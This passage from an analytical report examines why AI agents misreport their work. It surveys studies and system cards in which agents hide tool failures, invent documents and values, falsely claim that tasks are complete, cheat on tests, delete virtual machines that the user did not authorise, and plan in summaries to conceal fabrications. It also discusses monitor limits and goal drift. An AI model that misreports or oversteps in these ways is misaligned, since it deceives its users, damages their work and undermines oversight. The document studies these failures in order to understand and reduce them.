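| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B, 55.0%; Kimi-k2, 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is available | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B, 2.5%; GLM-4.5, 90.0% |
| There is no tool for downloading the document | 72.0% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 30.0%; two models, 97.5% |
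| The document doesn't exist online | About 60% | GPT-5, 0%; DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 82.5% |

For the unreadable file, the figures include only runs in which the agent also took its answer from the other file. In one run from another part of the study, the agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, so it picked a number and added a plausible explanation. In about 45% of runs where the requested document didn't exist, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name. Some then opened the invented document and analysed it as if they had downloaded it.

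These rates are high even though Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if the answer or the invented file gave any hint that the content was made up. This rule partly explains GPT-5's perfect score, because GPT-5 also invented files but labelled them as synthetic. However, in a related task where the document existed and the download tool was missing, GPT-5 hid the failure in 72.5% of runs.

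The paper's title describes the agents as deceivers, but the researchers' definition requires only that the final report look more successful than the run was, not that the agent intended to deceive. Many of the tasks also required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list, and an agent that has to reply with A, B, C or D has no obvious place to say that it couldn't open the file. For the three models that the researchers tested further, dropping this requirement lowered the rate of misreporting from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. The study therefore partly measures a conflict between two instructions.

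Even so, these models hid the problem in about half or more of their runs when they were free to answer as they liked. In a separate test, the researchers told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rates fell to between 25% and 50%. All three models date from 2025, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that a plain instruction to be honest helped a lot but didn't solve the problem.

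A later study found far lower rates with a simpler design. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model one question, such as the balance of a bank account, and one tool that could answer it. The tool returned something useless. Under instructions like those in a commercial product, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest reply in 14.1% of cases. A reply counted as dishonest if it presented, without a warning, a value that the tool hadn't supplied, or if it declined to answer for an invented reason.

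That average combines very different rates. The model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest in 45.3% of cases where the tool had blanked out the value and reported success. The benchmark contains eight kinds of failure in equal numbers, and in six of them the tool reports success. A different mix would change the average, and an operator whose tools always report their errors could expect a rate near zero from this model on questions this simple.

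This may not hold for longer jobs. The broken tools in the experiments by Guo and colleagues also returned error messages, but most agents hid the failure anyway. Those agents could look for an answer elsewhere, and often had to follow a required format or do a second task. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't isolate the reason. But an error message that keeps a model honest about one bank balance may not be enough when the agent can find another way to finish.

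### Invented content in research reports

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, can fill gaps in their findings with prose. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) introduces FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items for marking the results. It also introduces DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure that the team developed from about 1,000 reports by existing agents. The team used five language models to propose the categories, and three experts refined them by labelling samples.

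More than 39% of the failures arose while the agent was writing the report, and the team singles out professional-sounding content that the agent made up. Another 32% or so involved finding and checking evidence. The team concludes that the agents understood their tasks well enough but struggled to verify what they wrote.

The 39% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that 39% of the reports contained inventions. One report can have several failures, and the category includes other writing problems. The team calls the inventions "strategic", which suggests a motive that nobody can establish from a finished report. An agent that makes up a survey result may be hiding a failed search, or it may not have noticed that it had no source.

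Citation accuracy is a more direct measure for someone who has to use such a report. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, scored systems ranged from about 5 for Perplexity Deep Research to 66 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. The team thinks its more demanding prompts may have lowered some of the scores. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a list of references clearly did not guarantee that the agent had done the research.

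### Developers' own figures

The companies that build agents can study far more runs than outsiders can. They describe each model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Testing for this kind of failure is therefore now standard.

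Such figures are harder to compare. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the rate of false completion claims may not have fallen at all. Sol left 59 reviews incomplete on OverclaimBench and hid this in 56 of them, so a model could do much better and still mislead people often.

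The number of flags also depends on what the monitor can detect. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI states that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning its behaviour is harder to oversee, and this could explain some of the drop in flags. OpenAI also warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The same caution applies to other pre-release tests, including those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

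A rate of false completion claims in a system card needs the same scrutiny as one from any other study. If the rate excludes omissions, a model that writes vague reports will look honest. If it includes easy tasks that the model nearly always finishes, a low rate may tell an operator little about what happens when the model gets stuck.

### From the first guess to the false report

None of these studies tracks an agent all the way from an unchecked guess to a false report. OverclaimBench starts with the files an agent left unread, but an agent can leave files unread without guessing at anything. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, the guess and the false report appear in the same reply, so the agent cannot drift from the task between them.

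Guo and colleagues come closer to measuring this, since an agent that invents a document, analyses it and presents the analysis has gone through the whole pattern in a few steps. But they count the invented files and hidden failures, and don't measure how much work depended on each invention.

Tang and colleagues use labels that roughly match the three parts of confabulated progress: misdiagnosing the project, going beyond the request, and misreporting the result. They report which labels tend to occur in the same session, but not whether one episode led to another. For nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports, the cause wasn't clear from the log.

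A study of the whole pattern would start with a random sample of runs, including successful ones. For each run, a reader would mark the first guess that later work depended on, note whether the agent ever checked it, and compare each progress message with what the agent had seen by then. Sampling only failed runs would make guessing look more dangerous than it is, because many guesses are right and many wrong ones get corrected, as Claude's was in the astropy task.

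An operator can do this on a small scale with their own agent, although the result will be rough. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen runs show the full pattern, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

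## Why agents guess instead of checking, and what changes in training have done

Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The main explanations for confabulated progress start from those scores. Training will tend to produce agents that guess if a guess scores higher than an admission of doubt, and agents that misreport if a false report of success scores higher than an honest report of failure. The logic is sound, but outsiders can't see the training records that would show how much of the problem it explains.

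### Exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for writing it down and none for leaving a blank. Guessing is better at any level of confidence above zero, so a model tuned to score well on such exams should learn never to say "I don't know".

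Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a threshold, t, and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to decline. At 80% it can expect 0.2 points, so it should answer.

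Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, the source of the astropy bug. Its scoring gives Gemini's admission of failure no more credit than it would have given a false claim that the bug was fixed.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two small models tested without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor in the GPT-5 family got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it must have declined about half of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would average −0.51 points a question, against −0.04 for the newer model. A developer can evidently get a model to decline far more often and lose few right answers.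 But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that a different scoring rule caused the improvement.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why the guesses are so often wrong. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but they can't work out a private person's birthday from other birthdays. For facts of this kind, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof uses the model to sort valid statements from errors by how probable it rates them. The model's error rate when producing statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, so a model that answered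 everything with "I don't know" would escape it.

An agent's workspace is full of facts that follow no pattern. The tennis club agent could not have inferred the meaning of status B from any general rule, and the answer was presumably nowhere in its training text, but the agent could look it up, unlike a student in an exam.

### Why an agent might skip an easy check

The exam offers only a choice between answering and declining, but an agent can also check. Suppose a correct result earns one point, and checking guarantees a correct result but loses c points for the extra time and text. If a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and checking earns 1 − c, so checking is better when c is less than 1 − p. An agent that is 60% sure should check unless the deduction is more than 0.4 points, and the deduction for opening a bank statement is surely smaller than that.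 The exam argument therefore explains why an agent wouldn't admit to being stuck, but not why the agent at the tennis club left the bank statement unopened.

Overconfidence could explain why agents guess instead of checking. An agent that is 99% confident in its answer benefits from checking only if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.01 points. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an old model and was answering questions, not working as an agent, so the charts are only weak evidence about today's agents.

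Training may also discourage agents from checking their work. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's models often stopped before finishing a long task. He suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or cut them off and marked them as failures. Such training would encourage an agent to avoid extra steps, even useful ones.

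He also noticed that the models tended not to look for flaws in their own work. They wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass and avoided trying out the whole program, even when he explicitly asked them to. He guesses that failed tests tended to go with low scores in training. If so, checking risks a lower score, but only when it reveals a flaw the grader would otherwise have missed.

### Graders who see the report but not the work

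In training, a unit test can grade a bug fix automatically, but a person or another model has to grade a research summary or a plan. That grader may read the agent's report without checking what the agent did.

Suppose an agent has failed at its task. Admitting the failure earns h points, while falsely claiming success earns one point if the grader accepts the claim, which happens with probability q. The false claim has the higher expected score whenever q is greater than h. If an admission earns nothing, any chance of fooling the grader gives the false claim the advantage. If an admission earns 0.3 points, the false claim scores higher on average when the grader accepts more than 30% of such claims. The developer can also deduct k points for each false claim the grader catches, which raises the threshold for q to (h + k)/(1 + k). With an admission worth 0.3 points and a one-point deduction,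 the false claim scores higher on average only if the grader accepts more than 65% of such claims.

None of this requires the agent to calculate anything. If convincing reports of failed work keep scoring well, training makes them more common.

The exam argument depends on the chance that an answer is right, but here the agent's score depends on the chance that the grader believes it. An agent that knows its work has failed can still have a 90% chance of full marks if the grader reads only a confident report. The error penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose can't help in that case, because graders can't deduct points for an error they haven't found.

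If this explanation is right, false reports should be most common in work that is hard to check. The evidence so far fits, since Rahman and colleagues found faked results mostly in tasks with no automatic test. OpenAI similarly says its own models may learn to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Smyth and colleagues cite 2026 research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

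The same arithmetic shows why developers shouldn't reward every admission of failure. If "I couldn't do it" always earned 0.3 points, an agent would score higher on average by giving up on any task where its chance of success was below 30%. A developer can avoid this by rewarding admissions only on tasks known to be impossible.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt thinks poor grading of hard-to-check work has given models a broad tendency to look successful, possibly at the expense of being successful. He calls this apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes from a mix of habits that did well in training, along with motivated reasoning and confabulation. He doesn't believe the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging their users.

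Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other things while it waited, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote a plan that included testing, then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and ran none of the planned tests. The program's existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

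Greenblatt then tried to make agents finish their work. He gave them a checklist and changed the harness so that an agent could stop only by writing a set sentence promising, roughly, that it had done the whole task and followed every item. Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. If another agent reviewed the work and found something missing, Opus 4.5 would cite time limits that didn't exist. Another time, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail and told Greenblatt that the job was done.

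These cases show agents leaving work out and overselling the rest, but usually not making an unchecked guess that later work depended on. They also come from one experienced user, Greenblatt, who did not count successes and failures. He says the problem is more frequent and more visible in his work because his tasks are unusually hard and difficult to check, and his agents often run for a long time without supervision. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of the runs, but he doesn't know how far that extends to other work. OverclaimBench has since shown that overselling also occurs on feasible tasks with neutral instructions, so the way he uses agents can't be the whole explanation.

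### Limited ability and the wrong lesson

An agent might also misreport its work because it has lost track of it. After hundreds of tool calls, it may mistake steps it planned for steps it carried out. Greenblatt acknowledges that he can't say how much of the misreporting in many of his examples is due to ability and how much to misplaced motivation.

Another possible cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose every training task had a solution and the grader checked the work perfectly. An agent could learn to always hand over a finished product, which would be right for all of those tasks. If it later found that a file was missing, it might invent the contents, even though training had never rewarded it for inventing anything. Greenblatt also allows for something like this, as he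 is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded their current training tasks perfectly.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Graders reward convincing reports | Errors mostly flatter the agent, and they are most common where graders can't check the work |
| Limited ability | Agents also forget work they did do, can't correct the report when asked, and improve as models become more capable |
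| Goal misgeneralisation | Agents misreport in situations that their training left out, even if no false report ever earned a reward |

The direction of an agent's errors would be a useful test of whether poor memory causes them. An agent with a poor memory should sometimes report that it skipped a file it had read. OverclaimBench counts false claims of complete coverage but not false reports of skipped files, so it can't show how the two compare. Someone with access to the trajectories could count both.

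When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it would typically say at once that it hadn't. This suggests the agent could tell. But the question may have prompted it to look again, so its answer doesn't show what it had worked out when it wrote the report. The question may also have worked as a hint. Greenblatt mentions that asking an agent to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one, and in one case the agent kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. A fair test would put the same question to agents that had finished their work. If they also said they hadn't, the answer would be little evidence that agents can tell when their work is incomplete.

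Newer and older models are hard to compare. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, as the ability explanation predicts, though he credits most of the improvement to a context five times as long. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat more, but he had moved on to tasks that make cheating more likely. He thinks the problem is worst near the limit of what a model can do. If so, newer models will do steadily better on a fixed set of tasks, but users who give each new model harder work will notice little change.

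The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same solvable tasks, one with graders who inspect the work and the other with graders who read only the report, and then give both copies impossible tasks. If only the copy graded on its reports misreported, the rewards would be the cause. If both misreported equally, ability or misgeneralisation would be more likely. The explanations aren't exclusive, and a mixture seems most plausible. The strongest case is that grading plays a role, because this explains why false reports are concentrated in hard-to-check work and because a leading developer gives the same explanation.

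### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI acted on that explanation after its 2025 model o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. Transluce, a research lab, had reported earlier that year that a pre-release version of o3 claimed actions it had never taken.

For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection or a job far too large to finish. In others, OpenAI switched off a tool, made it return errors, or removed essential material from the user's request, such as an image the user was asking about.

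OpenAI then compared GPT-5, in its reasoning version, with o3. The figures are the shares of responses that it classed as deceptive, meaning that the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

On the coding tasks, deception fell for ten of the eleven kinds of obstacle. But all three tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the questions that a model should decline to answer, compared with 44% for o3. This smaller gain suggests that the training was better at teaching GPT-5 to handle particular situations than at teaching it a general habit of admitting when it can't do a task.

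Results from outside OpenAI also suggest that this training transfers unevenly. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 disclosed that documents didn't exist but usually hid that it had no download tool, even though OpenAI had trained it on tasks with disabled tools.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that o3 was more deceptive than GPT-5 on average, but GPT-5 did worse on a test of whether models report false values to serve a goal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave each model a goal in its instructions and recorded how often it reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and o3 in none. With a strong push towards the goal, the rates were 21% and 1%. In most of its dishonest runs, GPT-5 stuck to the false value when an audit followed. With the strong goal, it typically reasoned explicitly that the goal took priority. Reporting a false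 value to serve a goal is a different failure from inventing an answer when a tool breaks, and training against one may not help with the other.

A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI made for testing, reported false values in 93% of runs even without the strong push. Post-training can therefore greatly change how honest a model is. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on impossible tasks, because the two versions' training also differed in other ways.

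OpenAI also ran a monitor over a large, representative set of conversations from ordinary use, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. On OpenAI's own test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so it may be lower in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that GPT-5's reasoning was, on average, more informative to a monitor than o3's, so the drop in flags probably reflects a real drop in deception.

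The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 doesn't show how much the impossible tasks contributed, because the models differed in many other ways and OpenAI reports no comparison with an otherwise identical GPT-5 trained without those tasks. Still, the large gains on tests that resemble the training are strong circumstantial evidence that the tasks helped.

### What happened in later models

Misreporting continued after GPT-5, sometimes in new forms. GPT-5.1 Thinking used its calculator tool to avoid giving citations. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI was testing for this, for the behaviours described in the GPT-5 system card, and for unnecessary requests for confirmation. Such requests are a predictable risk when developers reward caution, because an agent can avoid hard work by asking permission to start.

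OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removed the final response from each conversation, had the new model write another and labelled the results automatically. Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI tested many categories with a lenient standard for significance and didn't correct for the number of tests, so chance could account for some of the changes. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Comparing one simulation with another removes part of that error, but a 30% drop is still modest.

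Sol did worse as a coding agent. When OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with simulated tools, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one session, Sol changed a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. When challenged, Sol found that the script simply assigned the known answer.

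In another session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it guessed. Without asking, it chose three other machines, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, especially at the highest reasoning settings, and it saw stronger effects when the instructions stressed persistence. This may be another cause of the pivots in confabulated progress. An agent that has learned to keep going will tend to work around a missing name when it should stop and ask. Greenblatt had the opposite complaint about Opus 4.5, that it stopped too early, and used forceful instructions to keep it working. Training an agent not to stop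 early may make it improvise more recklessly, unless the training also teaches it which obstacles it should not get past on its own.

The increase in harmful actions doesn't mean that Sol overclaimed more often as a coding agent. OpenAI normally puts overclaiming in a lower severity category than the one the published comparison focuses on. Sol had a high rate of misleading reports on OverclaimBench, but that benchmark has no figure for GPT-5.5 to compare it with.

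OpenAI reviewed cases that its monitor had missed in tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks. In its reasoning, Sol often recognised that the tools weren't available, but treated the failure as temporary, considered other routes or even planned to disclose it. The problem became clear only in the final response, which could present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had gone through. The Sol cases fit Greenblatt's explanation, based on habits, better than planned deception, although a written chain of thought may leave out part of what shaped the response.

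These results can't show whether the training on impossible tasks kept working. A model trained without it might have been much worse than Sol, or about the same. The results do show that whatever honesty training Sol received did not prevent false reports and harmful guesses in long coding sessions.

### Other ways to change the incentives

Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to add stated confidence thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, including SWE-bench. They think separate honesty tests would have little influence while guessing still raises scores on the main leaderboards. A coding agent, for example, might be told to submit a fix only if it is more than 75% sure the fix is right. An examiner could then raise the threshold and check whether the agent holds back more often. Kalai and colleagues support this proposal with a proof rather than a training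 trial, and it works best where a test can show whether the answer was right.

When work is hard to check, developers can grade an agent's report separately from the work, so that an honest report of a failed run earns full marks. OpenAI's "confessions" follow this idea. The grader would still need the trajectory or other evidence of what happened, because otherwise a convincing false report would earn the same marks as a true one.

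Training on examples of honesty is a more general approach. In 2025, Anthropic tested methods for making models honest and found that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on general anti-deception data was among the best. Prompts that encourage honesty also did well. The tests dealt with models that state things they believe to be false. But an agent that has lost track of its work, or never checked a guess, may believe its own report, and it isn't clear that the same training would help.

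Greenblatt is sceptical that training a model's character can make up for bad incentives, because in his experience it hasn't. He says the same of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't carry the behaviour elsewhere. He also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models had similar rates.

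Even so, he is fairly optimistic. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts assume that the tasks become harder as the models improve. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He expects failures that customers notice to improve first, because companies have a commercial reason to fix them. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what good work looks like and no program can test it.

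## How one guess turns into drift

Training may explain why an agent guesses, but the damage depends on what the agent does next. In the full pattern, when results contradict the guess, the agent makes small changes to its explanation instead of dropping the guess. Each change adds work, until the agent is working on those changes and no longer keeping track of the task. Experiments support some of these steps much better than others.

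### From a guess to a new goal

After the agent at the tennis club writes that status B marks the unpaid members, the claim stays in its context. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay about a group of agents that share a chat, points out that models don't learn while in use, so an agent knows about its own past actions only from its context and any memory files. When the agent later reads "B marks the unpaid members", it can find out where the claim came from only by looking for the tool result behind it.

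If the harness shortens the context, even that may become impossible. Tekofsky describes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* how OpenAI's o3 got stuck while trying to open a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. She suspected that o3 would forget they were invented after its memory had been compressed a few times. When she compared the models, she found that o3 often invented placeholder data and later forgot it was fake. She saw this in none of the other models, but she gives no counts.

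A summary can also pass on a plan to hide the guess. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on incidents OpenAI disclosed, describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that couldn't find some historical data. In its working summary, the agent proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These training rates may not hold for agents in ordinary use.

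Once the guess is in the context, it shapes which problems the agent tries to solve. The agent at the tennis club looks for a way to reach 61 members it assumes haven't paid, most of whom have no email address. It can look for addresses or print letters without finding out what B means. Its checks can also leave the guess untested. If it compares the number of letters with the number of Bs, both are 61, and the agent appears to have confirmed its work.

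Some results do count against the guess, and here it matters a great deal whether the agent still regards it as a guess. Suppose the agent starts out 80% sure that B means unpaid, and the only alternative is that B marks people who take the newsletter by post. Most of the Bs turn out to have no email address. Say the chance of that is 5% if B means unpaid and 90% if B means post. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B means unpaid is now

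(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18%.

The agent should now think its guess is probably wrong. But if it has written the guess down as a fact, the starting probability is in effect 100%, and the same formula gives 100% again, whatever the evidence. The agent then has to explain the missing addresses some other way, such as by careless record-keeping. Agents don't necessarily calculate like this, but the example shows why dropping a "probably" can do so much harm.

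Each explanation may be reasonable by itself, since clubs do keep careless records. Amending the guess also preserves the existing work, whereas abandoning the guess would mean throwing away the letters. Anthropic found something similar when it investigated cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached real systems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The false premise in those tests came from the instructions, not from a guess, so they are evidence only about how contrary evidence gets explained away.

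The amendments also create work. Letters need postal addresses, a template and a sorting program, and any of these can fail. If the sorting program stops with an error, the message is at the end of the agent's context, and the agent can tell at once whether a repair has removed it. The secretary's request is much further back, and it is harder to check whether the work meets it. Fixing the program could easily become the goal, as fixing indentation errors did in the astropy run.

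*The Best Lack All Conviction* describes an example from the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals. In November 2025 the goal was to write blogs, but most of the agents seemed to spend most of their time debugging an automatic testing system for a software project left over from October, when the goal had been to reduce global poverty. They were apparently following o3's lead. Claude Opus 4.5, which joined on 25 November, stuck more closely to blogging, perhaps because it hadn't taken part in the earlier work or perhaps because it was a newer model.

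### How small error rates add up

Long runs are risky even if an agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it makes an error on 2% of its steps, and an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on later steps. The chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors before they affect anything, its effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and its chance of a clean run over 50 steps rises to 0.996^50, or about 82%. An agent that repaired nothing would have to make one-fifth as many errors to do as well.

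| Steps in the run | Chance of no errors, 2% error rate | Chance of no unrepaired errors, 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 70 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

The table also shows that drift can make errors more likely by adding steps. If a workaround adds 20 steps to a 50-step job, the chance of a run without errors falls from 36% to 24%, even if the agent is just as careful on the extra steps as on the rest.

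These are the chances that a run has no mistakes. A run with mistakes can still succeed, because some errors don't matter and an agent may recover from others late in the run. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in about 30% of the runs that contained a mistake.

The 80% repair rate is also an average, so it may hide a lower rate for the errors that matter most. An agent will usually notice a typing error that stops its program, because the harness returns an error message, but a wrong guess about what the user's data mean produces no message. An agent could repair every typing error and none of these wrong guesses, and still have a high repair rate.

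### When one error makes the next more likely

The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the steps before it. This is a weak assumption for agents, because each step takes the earlier ones as input. An agent that has misunderstood a file will probably edit the wrong line, then misread the error that results.

Suppose the error rate is 2% per step until the first error and 10% from then on. The chance of 50 clean steps is still 36%, because a clean run never reaches the higher rate. But a run that goes wrong now contains 3.9 errors on average, compared with 1.6 if the rate stayed at 2%.

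Whether errors cluster matters when estimating an agent's reliability from old logs. Suppose an operator reviews 100 runs of 50 steps each and finds 100 errors, which is 2% of the steps. If the errors were independent, about 36 of the runs should be clean. If each affected run had five errors, 80 runs would be clean. Assuming independence would then make the agent look much less dependable than it is, while understating how badly it fails when it does fail. Counting the clean runs directly avoids the need for that assumption.

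The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is the most direct evidence that errors aren't independent. Models did worse after seeing more of their own mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The researchers compared accuracy at the same turn, so a longer history can't explain the drop. The mistakes in this experiment were wrong totals, though, rather than guesses about the task.

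*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, which is closer to guessing. The researchers split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, and a simulated user revealed them one turn at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at the start. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

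Laban and colleagues found that models often made assumptions in the early turns, tried to give a complete answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily. When the missing details arrived later, the models failed to use them properly. This is good evidence for one part of the mechanism, the survival of an early assumption despite contrary information. However, these models were only chatting and had no files to open or commands to run. An agent can look for the missing detail itself, but it may also do far more work on a bad assumption before anybody corrects it.

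Reasoning at length protected models from being misled by their own earlier output in the addition task. It is less clear whether it also protects agents in longer, less tidy work, and the best evidence comes from research on goals.

### Drift towards a competing goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long run. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with one assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served either that goal or a competing one, so money spent on one was unavailable for the other. The researchers could therefore measure drift by what the agent bought, without relying on what it said about its intentions.

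The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no distractions. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

In one test, the agent spent 30 simulated quarters under pressure to change its goal. It received news of competitors doing well, unhappy emails from staff and investors, and technical questions about unrelated subjects. Once it had begun to drift, it also received news articles praising the fund's strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the goal. When the agent's original instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to minimise emissions.

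Some of this may not have been drift. A human fund manager whose investors kept complaining might reasonably conclude that the goal had changed. Arike and colleagues also tried instructions that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal. These instructions significantly reduced drift in every model, so part of the original effect may have been a response to vague instructions. Some drift remained, although the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

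Another test resembles the last step of the mechanism, where a repair replaces the task. The agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money until the fund passed a certain size, then notice when that goal was complete and return to its real goal of cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. They could drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell the ones they had bought during the temporary phase.

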